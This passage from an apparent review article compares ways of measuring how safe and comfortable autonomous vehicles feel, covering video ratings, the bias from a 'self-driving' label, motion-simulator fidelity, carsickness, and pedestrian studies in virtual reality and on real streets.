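It is therefore misleading to compare how people feel when driving with how they feel in an AV. Strauch, Mühl and colleagues criticise earlier research for doing this in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*. In Charlton and colleagues' data, video viewers rated the same roads about 0.6 points riskier than drivers did. A researcher who asked people to rate their own driving and then a video of an AV could find a gap of that size even if the AV drove exactly as they had.

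Being driven by a person is a fairer baseline for riding in an AV than driving oneself, because passengers are often uncomfortable in ordinary cars too. *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange) confirmed an earlier survey's finding that discomfort, apart from motion sickness, is a real problem for front-seat passengers. Some of the unease people report in an AV may come from not being the driver.

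People may also differ in how much they mind lacking control. In *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, Hammond and Horswill found that drivers who like being in control intended to drive faster and were willing to pull out into smaller gaps. Such people might dislike an AV's cautious driving as well as their lack of control, but the study did not involve AVs.

The New Zealand results give some support for using video to estimate how passengers feel, since the viewers' average rating was close to the passengers'. But with only 10 passengers and 14 viewers, the study would usually miss a difference of less than about 1.2 standard deviations.

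Video ratings may also miss differences between roads, even when the average is about right. If viewers do rate easy and hard roads alike, a video study could miss that an AV feels worse on a winding road than on a straight one. The correlation of 0.79 between video and driving suggests this problem is limited, at least when viewers steer along with the video and rate it continuously, as Charlton and colleagues' participants did.

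These findings do not contradict Bansal and colleagues' suspicion that people judged danger poorly from above. The New Zealand videos showed the road from the driver's seat, and no group's average rating was above the middle of the scale. The roads had little traffic and the cars kept to the speed limit, so viewers had no near misses to judge. Viewers could overrate the danger of a quiet road and still underrate a close call, because both errors would push ratings towards the middle.

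### The same driving with a different label

A rater's beliefs about who or what is driving can also change the rating. To measure this effect, researchers have to keep the driving the same and change only those beliefs.

Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, showed 1,133 people in British Columbia, Canada, eight short clips of pedestrians using crossings without traffic lights in Vancouver. People drove all the cars in the clips, which were dark, recent saloons that could plausibly have been automated. The team told each participant that four of the cars, chosen at random, were self-driving. About half the participants therefore saw any given clip labelled "self-driving vehicle", and the rest saw it labelled "regular vehicle".

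After each clip, participants used a scale from −10 to 10 to rate statements about whether the vehicle had given way, whether the pedestrian had felt comfortable and whether the risk of injury was low. The self-driving label lowered the average score by 0.45 points for comfort, 0.35 for yielding and 0.20 for safety. All three effects are statistically significant but small, at about 1 to 2% of the scale.

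Gill and colleagues converted these numbers into passing time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Each extra second raised the comfort score by 1.12 points, so the label's effect on comfort equals 0.45 / 1.12 = 0.4 seconds. A car labelled as self-driving that leaves 3 seconds seems about as comfortable as an ordinary car that leaves 2.6. For safety, the equivalent is only 0.11 seconds. In an earlier study at the same places, the team found that cars need to leave 1.2 seconds more than bicycles to seem equally comfortable.

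The deception worked well. Before the team revealed it, only eight people wrote comments suggesting that they had seen through it. Afterwards, 102 said that they had not been deceived, but 60 of them had already reported differences in how the self-driving and ordinary cars drove, when there were none. The team excluded the other 42. Studies that ask people to describe how an AV drove may therefore record differences that do not exist.

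Gill and colleagues also estimated a separate bias for each person. They classified 41% of the population as sceptics, whose bias against self-driving cars was equivalent to at least a second of passing time. They classified 34% as optimists, who had an equally large bias in favour of them, and 25% as neutral. They conclude that a self-driving car would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than a human driver for 85% of people to feel equally comfortable.

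These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ. Each person rated only four clips with each label, so the individual estimates are very noisy. The average standard error for comfort was 3.16 points, or about 2.8 seconds. If everyone had the same 0.4-second bias against self-driving cars, errors of that size would still make about 42% of people look like sceptics, 31% like optimists and 27% neutral, which is almost what the team found. The figure for 85% of the population would also come out at about 3.3 seconds, even though everyone would need only 0.4.

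Some of the variation between people is real. For comfort, 13.5% of the individual estimates differed significantly from zero, compared with about 5% expected by chance. People who were enthusiastic about self-driving cars or comfortable with new technology also tended to rate the labelled cars more favourably. Subtracting the variance due to error leaves a spread of about 1.8 seconds between people and lowers the extra passing time for 85% of them from 3.7 seconds to about 2.3.

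This matters because a report for Vancouver's transport authority, *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), advised that AVs must leave 3.7 seconds more at crossings. The report also recommended that AVs carry a signal identifying them as self-driving to other road users, which a large majority of participants wanted. The experiment suggests that the signal itself would make crossings seem slightly less comfortable.

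People's stated views on AVs in general predict this bias poorly. Men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars than other participants but rated the labelled cars less favourably. Enthusiasm correlated with each of the three bias measures at only about 0.1, although noise in the individual estimates would make any real correlation look weaker than it is.

The participants also rated how a stranger on a screen had probably felt. The label could matter more for someone standing at the kerb, who has to work out whether the car will stop, because it changes what that person expects from the car.

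### Passengers, news stories and blame

Passengers seem to react to automation in much the same way. Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues (2020, *In the Passenger Seat*) had 50 people ride as passengers in a driving simulator on two drives with the same route and manoeuvres, one fully automated and one driven by a person. Participants rated the automated drive lower for perceived safety, comfort, enjoyment and how well they understood what the car was doing. Those who had trusted automation more beforehand felt safer and more comfortable. Passengers may have been responding to the human driver's presence as well as to their beliefs about automation.

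Labeling a car as autonomous does not always change people's answers. Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, had about 400 drivers in the UK and Hong Kong imagine negotiating for road space with an oncoming AV and with an oncoming human-driven car. Their answers did not differ between the two. The drivers reported what they would do, not how safe they would feel. Each person answered for both kinds of car, so some may have wanted to appear consistent.

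What people have just read can also change their view of AVs. Wong had 600 drivers read a news story about an imaginary crash in which an AV killed a pedestrian. One version focused on the victim, while the other described the car's equipment and gave the number of accidents AVs had prevented. People who read about the victim rated AVs less safe. A researcher's introduction to a study could also affect safety ratings, as it affected trust in the experiment by Kraus et al.

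The label may matter more when something goes wrong. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, describe a bias towards blaming driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges. Blame differs from perceived safety, but a rater who has just watched an AV hit a kerb may be judging both. The British Columbia clips showed only crossings in which nobody was hit, so they cannot show how much the label would affect ratings after a collision.

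Researchers can avoid the effect of the label by not mentioning automation, as Bansal and colleagues did in the merging study. Such ratings are suitable for comparing two planning programs, but they may slightly overestimate how favourably people will feel about a car they know is driverless. Researchers can collect ratings both with and without the label by telling a random half of the participants that the car drives itself.

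## Passengers' comfort ratings in simulators and on a test track

A label changes what people believe about a car, but passengers also feel the car turn and brake, which viewers of a video do not. To collect comfort ratings without a real car, researchers therefore need a simulator that moves, though no simulator can reproduce a car's motion exactly.

### How a moving simulator imitates acceleration

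People in a closed cabin feel changes in speed, not speed itself, so a simulator only has to reproduce acceleration, but even that takes a lot of room. The late-braking car at the crossing stops from 15 m/s by decelerating at 5.6 m/s² for 2.7 seconds. To reproduce this, a cabin that starts at rest would have to accelerate backwards at the same rate for 2.7 seconds. It would cover 20 metres and still be moving at 15 m/s at the end. The early-braking car would need 45 metres, because its gentler stop lasts longer.

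Most moving-base simulators stand on a hexapod, a platform with six legs that lengthen and shorten. Such platforms typically travel less than 1 to 2 metres in any direction, according to Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021), in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*. They list the travel needed to speed up and slow down once when the acceleration follows a sine wave. Their figures fit the formula

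travel = a / (2πf²)

where a is the peak acceleration and f is the number of cycles per second. With a peak of 2 m/s², a cycle of 2.5 seconds needs 2 metres, a cycle of 5 seconds needs 8, and a cycle of 10 seconds needs 32.

A program called a motion cueing algorithm turns the car's movements into ones the platform can make. It can scale the car's motion, multiplying every acceleration by a fixed factor. This shortens the platform's travel by the same factor, so with a factor of 0.5 the hard stop would still need 10 metres.

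The algorithm therefore also uses a washout filter, which keeps quick changes in acceleration and removes slow ones. In the simplest version, a steady push of strength a fades over time t as

felt push = a × e^(−ωt)

where ω is the filter's cut-off frequency in radians per second. At ω = 0.5, half of the push has gone after 1.4 seconds. The filter also creates sensations that the car never produced. During the early-braking car's six-second stop, the push has almost vanished by the time the car stands still. The end of the braking is then a new change, and the filter passes it on as a push of about 2.4 m/s² into the seat (before scaling), as if the stationary car had pulled away.

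Tilting the cabin can replace some of what the filter removes. If the cabin leans forward and the picture of the road leans with it, gravity pulls the passenger towards the windscreen much as braking does. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, explain that this works only if the cabin tilts slowly, because otherwise people notice the rotation. They limited it to 3 degrees per second, which suits long bends better than sudden stops. At that rate, the cabin would tilt 8 degrees during the 2.7-second hard stop, enough to simulate 1.4 m/s², a quarter of the real braking.

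Simulator engineers have to choose between reproducing the strength of a motion and reproducing its shape. Lilljebjörn and colleagues asked ten truck test drivers to compare three settings in a simulator with 7.5 metres of travel. The unscaled setting could reproduce a launch at 1.4 m/s² for three seconds. A second setting, scaled by a factor of 0.7, lasted five seconds. A third, also scaled by 0.7, relied heavily on tilt and could continue indefinitely. The nine drivers who finished could tell two launches apart when the acceleration differed by about 5.4%, and this threshold did not differ significantly between settings. Most still preferred the two settings tuned for launches to the one that relied on tilt. People may therefore be able to tell which of two cars brakes harder even when the simulated braking feels wrong.

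### Why felt and seen motion disagree

In a simulator with a motion platform, the screen usually shows the car's full movement while the platform reproduces a scaled-down version. The mismatch is larger in a fixed-base simulator, where passengers see the car brake but their balance organs sense no braking.

An experiment described by Bos and colleagues suggests that a simulator platform moving exactly as the pictured car does can feel as if it is moving too much. People sat on a moving platform and adjusted the motion on the screen until the two motions seemed to match. For movement in a straight line, they made the visual motion considerably larger than the physical motion. The difference shrank when the picture was wider and contained more objects.

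### Twelve manoeuvres on a track and in two simulator settings

Researchers from Daimler and two German universities tested this with passengers' comfort ratings in an experiment published in 2017. Of the 72 participants, 28 rode in a self-driving Mercedes on a closed test track. The other 44 sat in the Daimler moving-base simulator described in the first section, 22 in each of two settings. The team sent the accelerations recorded on the track straight to the simulator, so every group experienced the same manoeuvres apart from the changes the simulator made.

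The study used six automated lane changes and six decelerations. In the lane changes, the car moved left at 50 km/h to avoid a stationary vehicle, with a peak sideways acceleration between 0.43 and 2.68 m/s². In the decelerations, it approached a car travelling at 10 km/h and slowed down behind it. The decelerations differed in how early and how abruptly the car braked, and in how quickly it adapted to the one ahead. After each manoeuvre, people rated how well it matched their idea of comfortable automated driving, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (exactly this way). The team asked them to judge the manoeuvre, not the simulator.

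When the simulated car was placed across the simulator's rail, the platform reproduced 100% of sideways acceleration but only about 17% of forward acceleration and braking. When the car was placed along the rail, the platform reproduced 50% of sideways acceleration and 60% of forward acceleration and braking.

Like Klüver and colleagues, the team tested validity by checking whether the average or the pattern across conditions (here the six versions) differed from those in the real drive. The percentages below are effect sizes (partial η², the share of variation each difference accounts for after excluding variation explained by other effects).

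| Simulator setting | Manoeuvre | Average rating differs from the track | Pattern across versions differs from the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sideways, 60% braking | Deceleration | 1% (p = 0.42) | 3% (p = 0.24) |
| 50% sideways, 60% braking | Lane change | 4% (p = 0.17) | 3% (p = 0.16) |
| 100% sideways, 17% braking | Deceleration | 8% (p = 0.05) | 5% (p = 0.05) |
| 100% sideways, 17% braking | Lane change | 15% (p = 0.005) | 17% (p < 0.0001) |

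By comparison, the differences between the six versions had effect sizes of 47% to 57%, so people clearly distinguished the gentle manoeuvres from the rough ones.

The team concluded that the setting with 50% and 60% had both relative and absolute validity. The setting with full sideways motion had neither for lane changes and at best weak relative validity for decelerations. The lane-change result is surprising because the full-motion setting reproduced lane changes more accurately. A car moves only a few metres sideways when it changes lane, so the rail had room for the whole movement. People in this setting rated lane changes as less comfortable than people on the track did. As peak sideways acceleration rose, their comfort ratings fell steeply, while ratings on the track fell only mildly.

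### The advice to scale motion to 50–60%

The team attributes this to people underestimating speed in a virtual scene. If 50 km/h looks like 35 km/h, passengers expect a gentler sideways push during a lane change, so the full push feels too strong. Klüver and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which scaling sideways motion to 60–70% was best for driving performance or perceived realism. The Daimler team recommends scaling both sideways motion and braking to about 50–60%, for drivers as well as passengers.

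The evidence against full sideways motion is fairly strong, but the experiment cannot show that 50–60% is the best range. Its two settings differed in sideways scale, braking scale and the direction of the car on the rail. In the full-motion setting, passengers felt little as the car accelerated to 50 km/h and then felt the whole force of the lane change. That contrast may have made the lane change seem rough. A group with 100% in both directions, or 50% sideways and 17% for braking, would help separate these explanations.

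For braking, neither the 60% nor the 17% simulator setting is clearly better. The effect sizes for the pattern were 3% and 5%, and the team never tested the two settings against each other. The team also notes that the result for decelerations at 17% would not be significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for running several tests.

The team also did not run an equivalence test. With 28 people on the track and 22 in the matching simulator setting, the reported statistics imply a 90% interval for the difference in lane-change ratings that reaches nearly 0.9 standard deviations of people's average ratings. The experiment could therefore have missed a noticeable difference in comfort between the simulator and the track, in either direction. The match in pattern is more convincing than the match in level, because each person rated all six versions.

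The track and simulator groups consisted of different people, though they were similar in age and had almost the same share of women. After each manoeuvre, participants on the track drove the car back to the start themselves, while the simulator program loaded the next scene. The track group therefore got to know the car and regularly had control of it, which may have made them more at ease.

The manoeuvres came from an earlier road study in which people had classified such driving as comfortable. None resembled the late-braking car's stop at the crossing. The only other vehicle on the track was one the team had placed or controlled, so passengers had no reason to worry about what other drivers might do.

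The ratings also measured comfort, not perceived safety. The Daimler team believes that nobody can be comfortable without feeling safe and accepts that fear may have influenced the ratings, but most participants' comments were about smoothness and anticipation. The track group approached a real stationary car and might have felt more at risk than the simulator groups. There is no sign of this in their ratings, but there was little to fear at 50 km/h with gentle steering.

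### How motion changes the way people drive

Klüver and colleagues' experiment on distracted drivers shows how much even weak motion can matter. The table gives their estimates of how much more or less the drivers' lane position and time gap to the car ahead varied in the simulators than on the motorway.

| Simulator | Sideways / braking scale | Variation in lane position | Variation in time gap |
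|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-base, car across the rail | 70% / 18% | 10% less | 53% more |
| Moving-base, car along the rail | 30% / 20% | 10% more | 47% more |
| Fixed-base, 220-degree view | None | 30% more | 95% more |
| Fixed-base, 82-degree view | None | 44% more | 114% more |
| Fixed-base, seat and three flat screens | None | 36% more | 84% more |

When the simulator reproduced only 30% of the sideways motion, drivers kept their lane about as well as on the road (the difference was not significant, p = 0.073). Klüver and colleagues suggest that drivers who look away from the road can still feel the car drift in a moving simulator but not in a fixed one. Passengers in an AV often look away too, so they may also depend on felt motion to notice what the car is doing.

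None of the simulators reproduced the time gap that drivers kept on the road. Drivers followed more closely on the real motorway, perhaps to stop other cars from cutting in, so the traffic rather than the simulators may explain part of the difference.

Older drivers, and older women in particular, also controlled the car less well in the fixed-base simulators, while age and gender made little or no difference on the road or in the moving-base simulators. A researcher who compares age groups' ratings of an AV in a fixed-base simulator could therefore mistake an effect of the equipment for an effect of age. This is a guess, because Klüver and colleagues measured driving, not ratings.

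### Carsickness on a track and in a simulator

Motion sickness can distort comfort ratings, and it is also a problem in itself for passengers who read or watch films. Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, had the same 25 people ride in a real car on a closed airfield and in a simulated copy of the ride, on different days. Passengers solved sudoku puzzles and rated their sickness every 30 seconds on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The rides lasted up to 33 minutes and alternated calm driving with slaloms and stop-and-go driving. The team ended a ride when the passenger reached 7 or asked to stop.

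Average sickness was 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Of the 24 people with complete data, 14 stopped early in the car, while nobody did in the simulator. Sickness varied with driving style in both, and people who felt worse in the car tended to feel worse in the simulator (r = 0.57).

Talsma and colleagues conclude that the simulator has relative validity and that researchers may be able to convert its results with a fixed factor. Such a conversion is reasonable for group averages but doubtful for individuals, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only a third of the variation between people. Talsma and colleagues also report absolute validity for how quickly people reached each level of sickness, but the evidence for this is weak. People took longer to reach those levels in the simulator (p = 0.029), and the difference stopped being significant only after a correction for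 multiple tests.

The simulator scaled braking by 0.7 and sideways motion by 0.5, close to the Daimler team's advice, but its ride was far less sickening than the real one. The washout filter probably explains the difference. The slaloms and stops repeated every five seconds, and at the reported cut-off frequencies a simple filter would pass only about 14% of that sideways motion and 10% of the braking. After scaling, about 7% of each would remain. A scale of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the filter, and a setting that works for a three-second lane change may be useless for half an hour of stop-and-go traffic.

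Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026), in *Does the Testing Environment Matter?*, found much the same in a simulator with 0.67 metres of travel. Their 28 passengers reached an average of 1.07 on the same sickness scale while watching sports videos. A separate group of 47 had reached 2.34 in a similar ride on a test track and 2.74 on the road. The gap appeared only after about 13 minutes, so a short simulator ride might have looked valid. On a standard measure of how sickening motion is, the simulator scored nine to ten times lower.

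Bos and colleagues had argued that researchers can study carsickness in a simulator only if passengers see no artificial road and the platform truly replicates the car's motion. They also doubted the Daimler team's conclusion that moving simulators are useful for research on comfort. Talsma and colleagues partly met the first condition, since their passengers looked at a puzzle. Bos and colleagues' objection is weaker for brief lane changes, because sickness builds up over minutes and the Daimler passengers reported little of it.

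### Realism, safety and trust with and without motion

In Kotian, Jain and colleagues (2025), *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators*, 20 passengers took the same half-hour city ride four times, once without platform motion and three times with different motion settings. They felt least sick without motion but rated that ride the least realistic. One motion setting weakened the forces to reduce sickness. Passengers rated it about as realistic as the two stronger settings, and only one passenger stopped early, compared with four and six in the stronger settings. Kotian and colleagues suggest that the shape of the motion over time matters more for realism than its strength. This could help explain why half-strength lane changes matched the track, though a study of 20 people could miss moderate differences in realism.

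In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 22 professional drivers test two lane-assistance systems on a proving ground and then in a moving-base simulator. One system steers the car back when it drifts over the line, and the other keeps it in the middle of the lane. Overall ratings of perceived safety did not differ significantly between the car and the simulator for either system. In the simulator, which reproduced 75% of sideways motion, the drivers found the first system's corrections weaker and tended to feel less jerk with both systems.

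Wei and colleagues take the similar average ratings as evidence of absolute validity, but drivers can give similar ratings for different reasons. For the system that corrects drifting, how far the car overshot the line explained 42% of the variation in safety ratings in the simulator and none in the real car. Drivers in the simulator may have relied more on what they saw because they felt less of the correction. The difference could also be partly chance, since the study had only 22 drivers and made many such comparisons. All the drivers rated the real car first, so some may have repeated those ratings in the simulator.

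Two other experiments suggest that ratings collected without motion could be too favourable. In *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), people used hand and gaze controls in a vehicle while it moved and while it stood still. On average, they rated both trust (3.98 against 4.35, p = 0.001) and perceived safety (1.60 against 1.91, p = 0.007) lower in motion than at a standstill. Movement also made the controls harder to use, which may account for some of the drop. In *Fly Away* (2025), people in a simulated automated air taxi trusted it less when the simulator moved. None of them had flown in a real one, so it is unclear which group's ratings were closer to those of real passengers.

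None of these teams has compared perceived safety across a fixed-base simulator, a moving-base simulator and a real car. Papaioannou and Shyrokau are closest to comparing it across a moving simulator, a track and a road. Following the design of the earlier track and road experiment, they gave their simulator passengers questionnaires on trust and perceived safety after the ride. They have left the analysis of the answers to later work.

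## Pedestrians' judgements in video, virtual reality and on the street

Several teams have shown pedestrians the same manoeuvre in different media, and the pedestrians' answers often changed with the medium. This happened even though pedestrians only see and hear a car approach, so a film or a headset does not need the moving platform used to simulate a passenger's ride.

### One car shown in four ways

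Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving*, ran the same experiment in four settings. Participants stood at the roadside in a shared space, where cars and pedestrians use the same surface, while an AV approached from the left. The AV either yielded to them or went first, and signalled which only by changing speed. Each behaviour had a clear and an ambiguous version. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew what the car would do.

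On the street, 34 people encountered a Wizard of Oz car. Another 37 encountered a virtual car through a headset, and another 46 watched videos, some of the Wizard of Oz car and some of the virtual one. The table shows how often people misread the car.

| What the car did | Street | Headset | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded clearly | 0.0% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
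| Yielded ambiguously | 77.4% | 29.7% | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Went first clearly | 3.2% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Went first ambiguously | 71.0% | 40.5% | 31.7% | 27.9% |

People understood the clear versions far better than the ambiguous ones in all four media, so a carmaker choosing between a clear and an ambiguous way of braking would have made the same choice using any of them.

Which of the two ambiguous versions people misread more often depended on the medium. In the videos, they misread the yielding car about twice as often as the one that went first. In the headset, they misread the car that went first slightly more often, and on the street the two were about equally confusing. The headset results were the furthest from the street results when the car yielded and the closest when it went first, so no substitute was consistently closest to the street.

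The display probably accounts for some of this. When the same virtual car yielded ambiguously, 30% of participants misread it in a headset and 64% on a flat screen, a gap too large to be chance. The two kinds of video gave nearly the same results, so the computer graphics probably mattered less than the display.

### Recognition times and perceived criticality

The team also measured how long people took to recognise the car's intention and how critical (dangerous) the encounter seemed. Each cell gives the typical value for the clear version, then for the ambiguous one. The clear versions have higher criticality scores, so a higher score evidently means the encounter seemed less dangerous.

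| | Street | Headset | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition time, car yielded | 4.1 / 4.2 s | 4.5 / 4.8 s | 5.3 / 6.5 s | 5.6 / 5.5 s |
| Recognition time, car went first | 3.3 / 4.6 s | 3.8 / 5.3 s | 4.7 / 6.7 s | 4.4 / 6.8 s |
| Criticality, car yielded | 4.5 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| Criticality, car went first | 4.5 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |

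In all four media, people found the ambiguous versions significantly more critical and took longer to recognise an ambiguous car that went first. When the car yielded, ambiguity slowed them significantly only in the videos.

People recognised clear driving fastest on the street and slowest in the videos, perhaps because an approaching car's image grows more slowly on a small screen.

When the car went first in an ambiguous way, people on the street who read it correctly were much less sure of their decision than with the clear version (3.0 against 5.0, p = 0.003). In the other three media, their confidence did not fall significantly.

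The number of people in each of the table's comparisons closely matches the number who read the ambiguous car correctly, so the comparisons apparently leave out everyone who misread it. That left 11 people in the street comparison. The ratings therefore can't show how safe people felt when they wrongly concluded that the car would stop.

### Believing that a car will stop and stepping out

When the car yielded clearly, 52% of participants on the street said they would cross, compared with 62% in the headset, 67% for the video of the real car and 85% for the video of the virtual one. Everyone on the street understood that the car was yielding, but nearly half still preferred to wait.

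The most dangerous mistake is to cross in front of a car that is not going to stop. When the car went first in an ambiguous way, between 16% and 23% of answers in every medium were this mistake. The rates were similar because two differences cancelled out. People on the street misread the car much more often, but those who thought it was yielding were less likely to say they would cross (14 of 44, compared with 16 of 25 in the two sets of videos combined). The numbers are small, and most street participants count twice because they saw each version twice, but the results suggest that people are more willing to act on a guess when no car can hit them.

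The headset group did the button task and also walked across the virtual road when they thought it was safe, which the street group could not do. Half did the walking task first. With the button, 29.7% misread the car that yielded ambiguously, but only 2.7% made an error when walking. For the car that ambiguously went first, the error rates were 40.5% with the button and 5.4% when walking. The button task rewards early guesses, while a person about to walk can wait for more evidence. Misreading rates from button studies are therefore a poor guide to how many people would step in front of a car.

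### The same prototype in three representations

In *Context-Based Interface Prototyping*, Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and colleagues (2021) compared media but did not include a street condition. They filmed a real AV on a university avenue with a 360-degree camera. Strips of light around the car's front window showed what it was doing and whose ride it was. Participants imagined waiting for a shared AV that would have purple lights, while other people's cars had blue lights.

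Each of the 42 participants first saw the 360-degree film in a headset, the same film on a 24-inch monitor, or a computer-generated copy in a headset, with 14 people in each group. They then answered a questionnaire that matches the Jian scale, scored separately for trust and distrust.

| | 360-degree film in headset | Computer-generated scene in headset | Film on a monitor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
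| Trust (1–7) | 4.98 | 4.64 | 4.37 | 0.55 |
| Distrust (1–7) | 2.01 | 2.38 | 2.65 | 0.54 |
| Feeling of being in the place (1–5) | 3.15 | 3.21 | 2.32 | < 0.01 |

Ratings of the lights' user experience did not differ significantly on any of six scales, including how clear and how stimulating the lights were. Hoggenmueller and colleagues correctly conclude that the representation made no significant difference to trust, but this is weak evidence that it made no difference at all. The published averages and standard deviations give a 90% interval of about −0.1 to 1.3 points for the difference in trust between the two versions of the film, so the monitor could have lowered trust by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

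After the first questionnaires, participants saw the other two representations, and the interviews show that they paid attention to different things in each. People in the headset looked at the sky, the trees and the pedestrians. Two women distrusted a computer-generated man who stood near them, and one wondered what would happen if she punched him. On the monitor, 12 of 14 people correctly interpreted several of the light signals, compared with nine who saw the 360-degree film and six who saw the computer-generated scene.

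The headset seems to have made danger more vivid for some people. One participant watching the monitor thought the car could "gently bump into the pedestrian" without any problem, but changed her mind after seeing the same film in the headset. Others said they felt distant from the scene on the monitor. Bansal and colleagues attributed this kind of detachment to the top-down view, but here people reported it while watching roadside footage on a flat screen. The screen may therefore cause part of the detachment, though only a few people reported it and nobody compared the monitor with an overhead view.

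### Crossing in front of real and virtual cars

Three comparisons included real cars and asked people to move. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 people beside a test track, 30 wearing a headset, and 30 in a CAVE, a corridor of large screens that adjusts the picture to the viewer's position. Two cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 seconds between them, and participants stepped forward, without entering the road, if they would have crossed in the gap.

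People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the CAVE and 36.0% in the headset. Those who accepted a gap of about 3 seconds stepped forward 0.4 to 0.5 seconds later in the simulators than on the track. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 6 metres in that time. People on the track judged their decisions to be safer than people in either simulator did, although only the track had real cars.

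Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 30 participants still considered crossing when a virtual car was about 2 seconds away but wanted about 2.8 seconds with a real one, according to Schneider and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people are slower to make any decision in virtual reality, which could explain both results. Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back when they no longer wanted to cross, so a slow decision would make them look bold. In the track study, people had to step forward to cross, so a slow decision would make them look cautious.

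Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, had 18 people cross in front of a real AV in Spain and a virtual copy of it. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped in the trials that counted. It braked either gently, from about 39 metres away, or twice as hard, from about 19 metres. In half the trials, a light on the car turned from red to green to show that the car had detected the pedestrian.

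Without the light, people let the virtual car get closer than the real one before they decided to cross, and they felt less safe in the virtual crossing. The difference in felt safety was significant for gentle braking (p = 0.006) but not for hard braking (p = 0.08). With the light on, neither measure differed significantly between the real and virtual crossings.

On the street, people felt safer when the car braked gently, whether or not it had a light. In virtual reality, gentle braking made a significant difference to how safe people felt only when the light was on. People there also felt safer with hard braking and a light than with gentle braking and no light, while on the street the two did not differ significantly. A team that tested only in virtual reality could therefore spend its effort on the light when better braking would help pedestrians more.

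One reason may be that the virtual light was easier to see than the real one in bright sunshine. Interviews by Hoggenmueller and colleagues support this. Thirteen people who saw the 360-degree film first had trouble telling blue from purple, compared with four who saw the computer-generated scene.

Martín Serrano and colleagues report over 99% certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality when the car had no light. They got this figure by combining four measures using a method meant for independent tests, but the measures came from the same people in the same crossings. The figure is therefore too high, although most of the separate results are in the same direction.

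### Why the answers differ

Headsets can make distances look shorter than they are, but this does not necessarily change how people judge time. If everything looks 20% closer, a car 30 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s seems to be 24 metres away and approaching at 8 m/s, which is still 3 seconds away. Compression matters for people who judge the gap in metres. They will accept a 3-second gap more readily when the cars are faster, because it is 25 metres long at 30 km/h and 42 metres at 50 km/h.

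Schneider and colleagues found that pattern in both simulators, but it was not statistically significant on the track. The estimated effect of speed was 3.0 and 3.1 in the simulators and 2.0 on the track, each with a standard error of at least 1.25, so the same effect may have been present but weaker on the track. Limited resolution could also make fast cars harder to judge. If people can judge a virtual car only within 100 metres, they have 12 seconds to watch it at 30 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

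The lack of physical danger should make people bolder, and the answers about crossing in Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler's study fit that. But the people who had to move in virtual reality were mostly more cautious, perhaps because they worried about walls they could not see or found the equipment strange. Half of Martín Serrano and colleagues' participants had never worn a headset, and the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second. Their participants also faced little danger on the real street, since the car had a backup driver and always stopped.

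People watching a video also look where the camera points. For the monitor version, Hoggenmueller and colleagues turned the camera digitally to keep the AV in the centre of the picture. A pedestrian on the street has to find the car, and may be watching a cyclist or a phone when it starts to brake. Keeping the AV centred probably helped people read its light signals, and could make a subtle signal seem easier to notice than it would be on a street.

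Finally, the groups contained different people. The street group in the experiment by Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler averaged 41 years old and included people up to 81, while the headset group averaged 27. Age could explain some of the misreading on the street, and the published averages are not enough to correct for it. Schneider and colleagues recruited only adults aged 20 to 35, but their track was in Germany and their simulators were in France.

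Results from virtual reality can differ between cities. In *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) sorted virtual crossings into profiles from risk-accepting to highly cautious. Sessions with only AVs differed significantly from sessions with only human-driven cars in Newcastle, England, but not in Toronto. The researchers attribute this to differences in context.

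### Recent comparisons of virtual and real crossings

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, measured how 179 people of various ages walked and ran across a real road and across virtual copies of it in a large room and a narrow room. Their speed, stride length and how far they strayed from a straight line differed between the real and virtual crossings, but their limb angles did not differ significantly. In the large room, people walked straight for about the first 2.8 metres.

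The team recommends limiting virtual crossings to about that distance, in a large room and at normal walking speed. This is a serious restriction because the single lane in Schneider and colleagues' experiment was 4.8 metres wide. Data on when people start to cross may therefore be more useful than data on how they finish. Participants also estimated that dizziness began after about 17 minutes, which limits how many crossings one person can make.

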